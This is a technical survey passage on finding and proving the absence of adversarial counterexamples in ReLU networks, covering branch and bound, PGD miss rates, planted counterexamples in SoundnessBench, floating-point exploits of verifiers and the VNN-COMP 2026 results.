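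Once every a is fixed, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. The two-neuron network on which PGD failed from half of its starts has only four combinations of a values. Its margin loss is 0.9·ReLU(x) + 1.2·ReLU(−x) − 1 on the interval from −1 to 1.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs that fit | Largest margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | −0.1, at x = 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | 0.2, at x = −1 |
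| active | active | only 0 | −1 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | −1 |

The solver returns the counterexample x = −1 without depending on a choice of starting point. But a network with N neurons has 2^N cases, too many to list for a network of useful size.

Branch and bound skips most of them. It fixes the neurons one at a time and lets the a of each remaining neuron take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is quick to solve because it has no whole-number variables, and its maximum is never below the true one. If the relaxed maximum is negative, the branch contains no counterexample and the solver drops it. In the example, the relaxed maximum over the whole interval is 0.2, so the solver has to look further. Fixing the first neuron as active restricts the inputs to between 0 and 1 and lowers the maximum to −0.1, so the solver discards that half of the interval, which is where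 PGD gets stuck. The counterexample is in the other half. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the method also works on networks without ReLU neurons, provided that a bound is available for them.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many neurons can switch between active and inactive inside the ball. A neuron is always active if the lower bound l on its input is at least 0, and always inactive if the upper bound u is at most 0, so neither kind needs a binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by adding up the smallest or largest possible value of each weighted input, then compute tighter bounds only for the neurons that the rough ones don't settle. One of their MNIST networks has 48,064 ReLU neurons, and at a radius of 0.1 an average of 312 per image remained undecided.

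### How many counterexamples PGD missed

For five combinations of network and radius, the solver found either a counterexample or a proof that none exists for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Tjeng and colleagues report the share of images misclassified with or without an attack. Subtracting the images that the network misclassifies without an attack gives the counts below. Four rows are for convolutional networks of the same design, with 4,804 ReLU neurons, trained separately for each radius. The fifth is for a fully connected network with 400 ReLU neurons.

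| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Correctly classified images that have a counterexample | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 572 | 71 | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

In the last row, robust accuracy is 60.78% under PGD, but the true figure is 51.02%. The solver also found a counterexample for every image that PGD broke, so PGD's only errors were the counterexamples it missed.

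Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the distance to their closest counterexample and ran PGD once on each, from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the radius of the ball. Their explanation is that a run succeeds only if it starts somewhere from which the gradient leads to a counterexample. There are probably few such places if the closest counterexample is near the edge of the ball. They add that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its counterexamples lie just inside the radius, which would make it look robust under PGD.

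These shares probably overstate what a good attack misses today. They were measured with PGD, before AutoAttack existed. On the MNIST network for which Croce and Hein had a proven limit, AutoAttack missed at most 64 images at a radius of 0.3. The table covers a different network, so these results don't show how AutoAttack would have done on it.

How a network was trained affects how long the solver takes to check it. The convolutional networks in the table were trained by minimising a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which leaves few neurons that can switch. At a radius of 0.1, the solver took 3.5 seconds per image, with an average of 121 of these undecided neurons. A network of the same design, trained on PGD counterexamples instead, had 546 undecided neurons and took 136 seconds per image. The solver often reached its 20-minute limit on this second network, so Tjeng and colleagues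 could only place the network's error between 4.21% and 7.21%.

A large network can still be checked almost completely. The largest one tested, for CIFAR-10, has 107,496 ReLU neurons, and the solver left only 0.31% of the images undecided at a radius of 8/255. PGD found no counterexample for at least 77 of the 436 correctly classified images where the solver found one. But this network misclassifies 73% of the test images without any attack. The exact counts therefore come from networks that are small, easy to verify, or not very accurate.

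### How far an attack overshoots the closest counterexample

Closest-input searches can be checked the same way. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the size of the change plus a weighted margin loss. Their MNIST network has three layers of 24 hidden neurons. They ran the attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, giving 90 searches for each network and distance.

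For each search, they used Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues had used on ACAS Xu, to check whether a counterexample existed closer than the one the attack had found. They repeated the check by bisection until the smallest distance was known to within 0.001. Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network. The attack's counterexamples were at an average distance of 0.042, and the closest ones were at 0.038. On an adversarially trained copy of the network, it finished 81 searches, with averages of 0.211 and 0.193. On both networks, the closest counterexamples were on average about 12% closer than the attack's.

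Twelve percent may be too low for the ordinary network, because more than half of its searches ran out of time. It is also an average, and in many cases the closest counterexample was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. When the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for the others too. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to a gradient that initially led away from the closest counterexample. If they first moved the image a little towards that counterexample, gradient descent found it. Small random moves didn't help much, which suggests that more restarts would be a slow remedy, at least on this network.

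An overshoot of this size explains why misses cluster near the edge of a ball. An attack that overshoots by 12% still finds a counterexample inside the ball if the closest one is at half the radius, but it fails if the closest one lies between about 0.89 and 1 times the radius. How much the overshoot distorts robust accuracy therefore depends on how many inputs have their closest counterexample in that band.

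Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to test a defence without relying on any attack. On the 35 searches that Reluplex finished for both the original and the adversarially trained network, adversarial training increased the average distance to the closest counterexample from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of the 35, the distance decreased, by 12.8% on average. No future attack can change this result, but it covers only 35 pairs of image and target class on a tiny network.

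### Searching over neurons instead of pixels

A solver that can prove robustness does more work than an attacker needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, keep the search tree but explore it in a different order. A verifier usually explores the branch with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. Counterexamples are at the bottom, where every neuron has a fixed state, so a search for them should go deep quickly.

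Their attack, BaB-Attack, combines several searches:

- It expands the tree by several levels at once and computes an upper bound on the loss in thousands of branches in parallel on a graphics processor.
- It drops every branch with a negative bound, and samples a limited number of the others to expand next. Branches with higher bounds have a better chance. With bounds of 5 and 1, for example, the first draw picks the higher one about 60% of the time.
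- It passes the most promising branches to an ordinary mixed-integer solver, which now has far fewer neurons to decide.
- It runs PGD from many starts and keeps the inputs that came closest to a wrong label. It then frees some of the neurons in those near misses and searches the neighbouring patterns.

Because the attack uses sampling, it can skip the branch that holds the counterexample. With backtracking it would eventually visit every branch, but Zhang and colleagues consider the time and memory this would take infeasible on most networks. The attack can therefore falsify robustness but not verify it.

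Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on hard instances, which Zhang's slides on the method, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, define as those that no verifier can prove robust and that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts can break. On such instances, BaB-Attack found counterexamples that strong gradient searches had missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that it was about ten times faster than giving the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, and that it often found more counterexamples. Because the test contains only inputs on which the gradient searches had failed, these results don't give a miss rate for ordinary inputs.

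### Counterexamples planted in advance

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks trained to have a counterexample at a chosen point, rather than solving networks after training. If a verifier claims a proof on a difficult instance and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody can normally tell whether the proof is right. When a counterexample has been planted, its existence proves the claim wrong.

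They built each network in four steps:

1. Draw 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, give each a random label out of two, and make sure that the balls around them don't overlap. The radius is 0.2 or 0.5.
2. For ten of these inputs, choose a counterexample by changing every coordinate by between 98% and 100% of the radius, up or down at random. This puts it close to a corner of the ball.
3. Train the network on the sum of two losses. One pushes the wrong class ahead at the planted inputs, but only by 0.01. The other is ordinary adversarial training on all 20 inputs, with up to 150 PGD restarts of 150 steps each.
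4. Attack the finished network with much more compute, and throw out every planted case in which an attack finds a counterexample.

The two losses in step 3 conflict, because adversarial training is meant to remove the kind of input that the other loss creates. Training against a fresh set of PGD results each time produced no hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training on the PGD results of the last 300 rounds together. Four test designs each kept, on average, at most 1.2 of ten hidden counterexamples without the limit of 0.01, and between 5.8 and 10 with it.

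In step 4 they used PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or up to five million gradient computations per input, and AutoAttack. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. They missed at least one in 25 of the networks, at least seven in 22, and all ten in 10. The one network where the attacks found every counterexample uses average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches with their mean, and has 25 inputs and a radius of 0.2.

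The hidden counterexamples lie so close to the decision boundary because of how the network is trained. The loss stops falling once the lead at a planted input exceeds 0.01, and it rises for every wrongly labelled input that PGD finds nearby. The wrongly labelled region therefore shrinks until PGD no longer finds it. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted inputs to the nearest correctly labelled input on two networks. It averaged 0.00026 on one with a radius of 0.5 and 0.00073 on one with a radius of 0.2. They used PGD to find these nearest inputs, so the true distances may be smaller. The first network takes 25-dimensional inputs. If its wrongly labelled region extends no further than 0.00026 in any coordinate, a random start would land in it with a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸², and there is no reason for the gradients outside the region to point towards it.

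The choice of loss can't be the cause here. With two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin loss does, so signed steps on either loss move in the same direction until rounding interferes. AutoAttack is also weaker with two classes, because its targeted DLR loss needs at least four.

"Hidden" means that those attacks missed the counterexample. Some verifiers run their own searches, and a few found counterexamples that had survived step 4. One version of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which splits the ball into smaller boxes, falsified an average of 65% of the hidden cases on two networks with a smooth activation function, although one of those networks has only one hidden case. On most other networks the verifiers found very few counterexamples or none.

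On the benchmark, three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) wrongly reported proofs of robustness for some inputs with a planted counterexample. The first two share a software library that silently assumed, for average pooling, that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers used the test cases to help fix the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

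Tjeng and colleagues counted every counterexample that PGD missed on networks not designed to fool it, so their figures are real miss rates, but only for the kind of network that a solver can handle. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples and kept only the cases that attacks missed, so their miss rate is 100% by construction. They showed that such networks exist and are fairly easy to produce, so no fixed number of restarts is enough for every network. This is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such counterexamples, because the data are random numbers and the training deliberately hid the counterexamples.

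### When the answer depends on the arithmetic

All of these checks assume that an input either is a counterexample or isn't, but near a tie the answer can depend on the arithmetic. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while deployed networks round every result. Suppose that class 0 scores exactly 1. If class 2 scores 0.99999998, 32-bit arithmetic rounds that score to 1 and creates a tie that doesn't exist in exact arithmetic. If class 2 scores 1.00000004, exact arithmetic gives a violation, but the score again rounds to 1 and the network has only a tie.

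Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to contradict MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. Changing one pixel by less than a millionth made a network's outputs jump about irregularly, even though no neuron switched between active and inactive, so the jumps came from accumulated rounding. Jia and Rinard looked for an image on which the proof holds by less than the size of these jumps:

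1. Take a test image that the verifier proves robust, and darken it by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Bisect until the verifier proves robustness at one factor but not at another that is less than 10⁻⁷ smaller.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the ball around the darkened image at which the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input, stay inside the ball, and keep the changes that reduce the lead, until the real network gives a different label.

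The one-number example shows why step 1 can always succeed. The ball of radius 0.8 around x = 0 contains no counterexample. As the centre moves left, the edge of the ball approaches the boundary at −5/6 and reaches it when the centre is at −1/30. With the centre just to the right of −1/30, the network is robust by as small a margin as one likes. Jia and Rinard prove that an input with such a small margin exists for any continuous network that is robust around some input of a class and doesn't give that class to every input.

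Jia and Rinard found contradictions for all five convolution implementations they tried, on CPUs and GPUs. Rounding errors differ between these implementations, so each one needed its own search. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so an input can be inside the ball in one format and outside it in another. They therefore accepted only inputs that lie inside the ball in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

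*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) finds adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images, so such examples are not limited to the darkened images.

*No Soundness in the Real World* also describes an attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021) that exploited numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver, rather than the network's own rounding. Verifiers that round carefully when computing bounds avoid this problem, but the paper argues that they bound the network's exact output when they should bound the output of the deployed software. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, and in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of additions can also change the result. Someone who builds such a sum into a network can make the network behave differently on different machines. The paper reports that every verifier it tested failed on networks of this kind.

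An adversarial example is therefore the same thing as a counterexample only if both terms refer to the same arithmetic, ball and label. If the property concerns the network in exact arithmetic, an input that fools the deployed software may not refute it, and a correct proof doesn't rule out such inputs. If the property concerns the deployed software, the search has to run on that software, which is also how the organisers of the verification competition check a claimed counterexample. Even then, one run may not be enough, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time and so can give the same input different labels. *No Soundness in the Real World* counts the property as violated if any possible order gives a wrong answer, so a real counterexample may fail to reproduce on the next run.

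For an ordinary network, the mismatch matters only very close to a tie. Jia and Rinard allowed for an error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the verifier, and the target lead for the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench is 0.01, more than 3,000 times as large. The counts by Tjeng and colleagues come from a solver that rounds, so a few images close to a tie could be counted wrongly. The 976 images that PGD missed at a radius of 0.4 are more certain than the proofs, because anyone can run the counterexample for each image through the network.

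## Falsification inside verifiers and in the yearly competition

Gradient search is often the quickest way to find a counterexample, so many verifiers run an attack before attempting a proof. Some reuse the result of a failed attack.

### Attack, bound, split

A combined verifier adds an attack to branch and bound. It takes a region of inputs, such as a ball, and works as follows:

1. Run a gradient search on the margin loss over the region. If the loss rises above zero, return that input and stop.
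2. Compute an upper bound on the loss that holds for every input in the region. If the bound is below zero, the region contains no counterexample.
3. If neither step gives an answer, cut the region in two and start again on each part.

The property holds if every part ends in a proof, and fails as soon as one part yields a counterexample.

The simplest bound comes from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with the range of values it can take. Consider again the two-neuron network whose margin loss is 0.9·ReLU(x) + 1.2·ReLU(−x) − 1, on which PGD fails from half of its starts. If the first search starts at x = 0.1, the loop runs like this:

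| Region | Where the attack ends | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | x = 1, loss −0.1 | 1.1 | undecided, cut at 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x = 1, loss −0.1 | −0.1 | proof |
| −1 to 0 | x = −1, loss 0.2 | not needed | counterexample |

The first bound is loose because interval arithmetic lets both neurons reach 1 at once, which no single x can do. Cutting at 0 switches one neuron off in each half, which makes the bound exact. The cut also helps the attack, because a search confined to the left half can no longer climb to x = 1. On the ball of radius 0.8, where the network is robust, the bound is 0.68 for the whole ball but −0.28 and −0.04 for its halves, so the same cut completes a proof.

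Verifiers vary these steps, according to the teams' descriptions in the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. NNV simulates a fixed number of inputs instead of running a gradient search, then tries increasingly exact proof methods. Agate, by one of the designers of DNNF, runs the attack and the proof in parallel. SuperSimple performs steps 1 and 2 and never splits.

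### Charon: reusing the point the attack reached

A failed attack still returns an input, usually the one it found with the smallest gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a verifier that uses this input to plan its next proof attempt. Charon's attack runs PGD on the margin loss with the sign reversed and returns an input x*.

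Charon has two decisions to make. One is how to enclose the network's possible outputs. A box is quick to compute but loose. A zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides, is slower but can record how several numbers vary together. A union of several boxes or zonotopes is tighter still. The other decision is where to cut the region if the proof fails. Charon bases both on four numbers:

- the distance from the centre of the region to x*
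- the lead of the correct class at x*
- the size of the gradient at x*
- the average side length of the region

If the correct class scores only slightly higher than the next class at x*, the proof will probably need a tight enclosure. Charon splits the input box along one coordinate, either the one with the longest side or the one with the most influence on the correct class's score, and places the cut between the centre and x*.

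Anderson and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a method for optimising functions that are slow to evaluate, to choose the weights that turn the four numbers into decisions. They trained on only 12 robustness properties of an ACAS Xu network. The penalty was the running time for each solved property and 1,400 for each one still unsolved after 700 seconds.

In Charon's worked example, a small network computes "exclusive or", and the region is the square where both inputs range from 0.3 to 0.7. The first attack finds no counterexample, and a single zonotope is too loose to prove robustness. Charon cuts the square at 0.5 on the first input and proves the left half. It then cuts the right half at 0.42 on the second input and proves both pieces, one with a box and the other with a zonotope. None of the five attacks finds a counterexample, but their end points help Charon choose the cuts and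 enclosures.

This loop may never end. If a region contains a counterexample that PGD keeps missing, no sound bound can fall below zero there, and the verifier keeps cutting the region. Anderson and colleagues avoid this by letting Charon return x* whenever the correct class leads by no more than a small δ. They prove that Charon always stops if each cut shrinks the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor and the diameter of the output enclosure is at most a constant times that of the region.

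After enough cuts, the difference between any two scores varies by less than δ within the enclosure. If the correct class leads by more than δ at x*, it then leads throughout the region and the proof succeeds. Otherwise, Charon returns x*.

However, a returned input may not be a counterexample. On the one-number example with radius 0.8 and δ = 0.05, Charon could return x = −0.8, even though the correct class still leads by 0.04 there and the network is robust. Checking the label removes the false alarm but doesn't settle whether the network is robust. The guarantee also gives little indication of running time. In 784 dimensions, halving the diameter of a cube by bisection takes 784 successive cuts, one per pixel.

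Anderson and colleagues, who designed Charon, tested it on 602 problems over seven image-classification networks, none of which they had used to train its policy. Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, two earlier verifiers. The input regions came from brightening attacks, which only make pixels brighter, so the figures don't carry over directly to ℓ∞ balls.

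### Which part to search first

After splitting the problem into parts, a verifier has to choose the order in which to examine them. The order makes little difference if the property holds, because every part needs a proof, but a good order can save almost all of the work if the property fails. For example, repeated bisection to ten levels gives 1,023 regions, but a verifier that picks the correct half each time reaches a counterexample at the bottom level after examining ten of them.

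Eager falsification, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies this idea to wrong classes. It treats each wrong class as a separate problem and starts with the class most likely to overtake the correct one. In the one-number example, starting with class 2 gives the counterexample immediately, while starting with class 1 requires one extra proof. A bad ranking only delays the answer, because the verifier eventually reaches every class, unlike an attack limited to the top few.

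Two methods from 2025 rank the regions in a verifier's search tree in a similar way. Fukuda and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between regions that look promising and regions it has rarely visited. Guanqin Zhang and colleagues first visit the regions that seem most likely to contain a violation. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, draws on all three ideas. The organisers ran only the complete tool, so its results don't show how much each idea helps.

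Output bounds can also narrow the search directly. A common way to bound a ReLU network is to replace each undecided neuron with a straight line that lies above it. For the two-neuron network on the interval from −1 to 1, this gives

margin loss ≤ 0.05 − 0.15x

The right-hand side is positive only for x below 1/3, so any counterexample must lie there and the verifier can discard the rest. Recomputing the lines on the interval from −1 to 1/3 gives the bound −0.475 − 0.675x, which is positive only below about −0.70. Neither neuron switches on the remaining interval, so the bound there is exact, and it is positive only below −5/6. All inputs in that range are counterexamples, which the verifier has found without taking any gradient steps.

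Deep networks rarely give such a clean result, but verifiers use the same principle. CORA repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs, guided by the property. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN added a procedure that discards parts of a region once they are known to be safe, as its team explains in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. The team says this cut the problem size and total running time by more than half on problems about the stability of neural-network controllers.

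### Verifiers as a source of adversarial examples

A counterexample to local robustness is an adversarial example, so a verifier can also supply training data. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled images a person should label next. Each label costs money, so *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (Spiegelman, Amir and Katz, 2025) uses a verifier to get more training examples from each one.

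After each round of labelling, they used the verifier Marabou to search near every new image for an input that the network labels differently. When it found a counterexample, they excluded a narrow band of values around it and searched again, up to ten times per image. If the verifier found nothing, they enlarged the ball slightly. They added every counterexample to the training set with the label the person had given the original image.

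They compared this with up to ten examples per image from the fast gradient sign method, made by varying the step length between 0.05 and 0.1. Each row of the table is a different rule for choosing the images to label. The score is the area under the curve of test accuracy against the number of labels, scaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

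| Selection rule | No added examples | Gradient sign | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE (large and varied gradients) | 0.6423 | 0.6691 | 0.6790 |
| DFAL (closest to the decision boundary) | 0.6394 | 0.6688 | 0.6691 |
| Random | 0.6329 | 0.6598 | 0.6642 |

Marabou's examples gave the best average under each rule, but most of the gain came from adding adversarial examples of either kind. The extra gain from using Marabou's examples instead of gradient examples was between 0.0003 and 0.0099, which hardly supports the abstract's claim that the verifier's examples contribute "substantially more". Marabou's examples did better than the gradient examples in six of the nine combinations of rule and dataset, and worse in three. Their advantage was most consistent on CIFAR-10, where adding gradient examples was slightly worse than adding none.

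Spiegelman and colleagues suggest that variety explains the difference. The gradient sign method moves along a single direction, whereas a verifier can find counterexamples anywhere in the region. They measured the distances between the examples in the last hidden layer of each network, and Marabou's were further apart in all nine cases. But they computed each set of distances in a different trained network, so the scales may not match. They also didn't test PGD with random restarts, which can also find varied examples and would be the natural comparison for a verifier. The networks had one hidden layer of 32 or 128 neurons, and Marabou could take up to 30 minutes per query.

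Marabou searched only for inputs that change the network's prediction to the runner-up class. When the network already misclassified an image, it may have classified some of the inputs found around that image correctly. This probably happened often on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy scores were below 0.4. Such inputs can still be useful for training, because they keep the label that a person gave the image.

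### The competition and its 2026 rule for counterexamples

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020. In 2026, thirteen tools took part, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect result, and earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

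Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another reported a counterexample that satisfied only the relaxed constraints.

For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. They then ran the network on it in a fixed software environment and checked the outputs. They classed the counterexample as correct if the outputs violated the property exactly, and as correct with tolerance if the outputs fell short by at most 10⁻⁴.

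In the one-number example, suppose the ball has radius 0.8333, just below the critical radius of 5/6, so the network is robust on it.

| Input returned | Margin loss | Treatment under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8334 | 0.00008 | rejected, because the input is outside the ball |
| −0.8333 | −0.00004 | correct with tolerance |
| −0.83 | −0.004 | rejected, because the outputs miss by more than 10⁻⁴ |

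A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the inputs would have let the first row count as a violation. Under the new rule, the second row earns full points but can't be used to penalise a tool that proved robustness, so two contradictory answers can still both score. The organisers concede that inputs extremely close to the boundary may change category depending on the details of the arithmetic, because their reference run also rounds.

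Agate scored 0 in the competition because a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, Agate had 661 penalties and the best tools found 662 violations, so its attack had probably found nearly all the violations.

### A simple baseline against the winner

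Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline for what an ordinary user could achieve. It runs PGD once, then tries two methods that bound the output with straight lines. The second method also adjusts the lines to tighten the bound. If neither gives a proof, SuperSimple returns "unknown". The table compares SuperSimple with the winner, α,β-CROWN, and with SobolBox, a black-box tool that does not use the network's gradients.

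| Tool | Benchmarks | Counterexamples | Proofs | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 24 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 11 | 355 | 204 | 2 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Searching is thus the part of the job that a simple program does best. The totals hide where the gap of 175 counterexamples comes from, and the results for single benchmarks make this clearer:

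| Benchmarks | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Eight on which SuperSimple solved nothing | 95 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 34 |
| safeNLP | 662 | 662 |
| The other 13 | 330 | 311 |

More than half of the gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple has no results. The largest part is 36 violations on traffic-sign recognition networks that round their internal values to +1 or −1. Ordinary gradients don't help on these networks, for the same reason as with thermometer encoding. Vibecheck, which came second overall, found 22 of these violations, and PyRAT found one.

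Two more benchmarks contain deliberately constructed problems. SoundnessBench has planted counterexamples that standard attacks miss. SuperSimple found none, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN 45, so a stronger search can uncover many of them. SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas as networks, and a counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties are on this benchmark. The organisers don't give the cause, but PGD moves inputs in small steps and could easily stop slightly away from 0 or 1, which the exact rule would reject.

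On the remaining 14 benchmarks that the two tools share, PGD found 973 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 992. SafeNLP accounts for about two thirds of SuperSimple's total, and without it the counts are 311 and 330.

SobolBox spreads sample points evenly over the region, then refines those with the most extreme outputs using general-purpose optimisers. It found 203 of the 662 violations on safeNLP, where each instance has a limit of 20 seconds. On its other ten benchmarks it found 152, against 165 for α,β-CROWN. On SAT ReLU it found 49 counterexamples to SuperSimple's 34, probably because it has a mode that rounds its samples when inputs are binary. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it found 42 to SuperSimple's 38. This fits the earlier finding by Shriver and colleagues that random testing worked best on the ACAS Xu networks.

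Gradients matter more when a network has many inputs. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image benchmarks, SuperSimple found 33 and 35 violations, while NNV, which begins with simulated inputs, found 12 and 10. The tools also differ in their proof methods and running times, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the search method.

### Instances nobody has settled

The competition offers stronger evidence than a tool's own paper, because one group runs every tool on the same instances and checks each counterexample. However, the organisers overlap with the entrants, as six of the 2026 report's nine authors belong to a team that entered. Participants also propose many of the benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24. This doesn't seem to have helped the team's score, since α,β-CROWN received 100 on all 17 benchmarks that others proposed and averaged 92 on its own.

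How proposers choose instances affects comparisons between search and proof. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, α,β-CROWN's team left out images that CROWN, a basic linear bounding method, could prove robust. SuperSimple relies on CROWN and an improved version of it, and it proved nothing on either benchmark, where the winner proved 266 instances. Part of that gap therefore comes from the selection. Proposers can also make instances harder to attack. The proposers of a benchmark on electrical power networks adjusted their properties until a simple PGD search no longer falsified them easily. SuperSimple found no violations there, and α,β-CROWN found six.

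Nobody knows exactly how many of the 3,373 instances are violated. α,β-CROWN left 209 unsettled, and Vibecheck found one more violation than α,β-CROWN on TinyImageNet. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are right and its counterexamples are exact violations, between 1,183 and 1,391 instances are violated, and SuperSimple found between 72% and 85% of them.

The miss rate can be measured more precisely on the 13 benchmarks where α,β-CROWN settled every instance. SuperSimple has results on nine of them, where it found 802 of 827 violations. Without safeNLP it found 140 of 165, a miss rate of 15%. This is within the 11% to 43% range that Tjeng and colleagues found when they used an exact solver to measure PGD's miss rate, although the networks and attack settings differ. The 15% figure relies on proofs that nobody has checked independently.

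A claim that a property holds is much harder to check than a counterexample. SobolBox reports "holds" when its samples and optimisers find no violation, and its designer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition credits them unless another tool produces an exact counterexample. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "holds" raises the expected score whenever the guess is more than 94% likely to be right. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox received credit for nine such answers, while the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, could prove only eight, so at least one of the nine was for an instance that α,β-CROWN did not prove.

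The vision-transformer benchmark raises the same problem on a larger scale. Its proposers removed every image that PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts could break, and they warn that the remaining instances may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT reported all 200 as robust. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may be better at this kind of network, or it may have been wrong on some of the other 77. Its ten penalties elsewhere, seven of them on one benchmark with eight known violations, are a reason for caution, though they may also reflect missing counterexamples. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to support a "holds" answer with a proof that others can check, as they can already check a counterexample.
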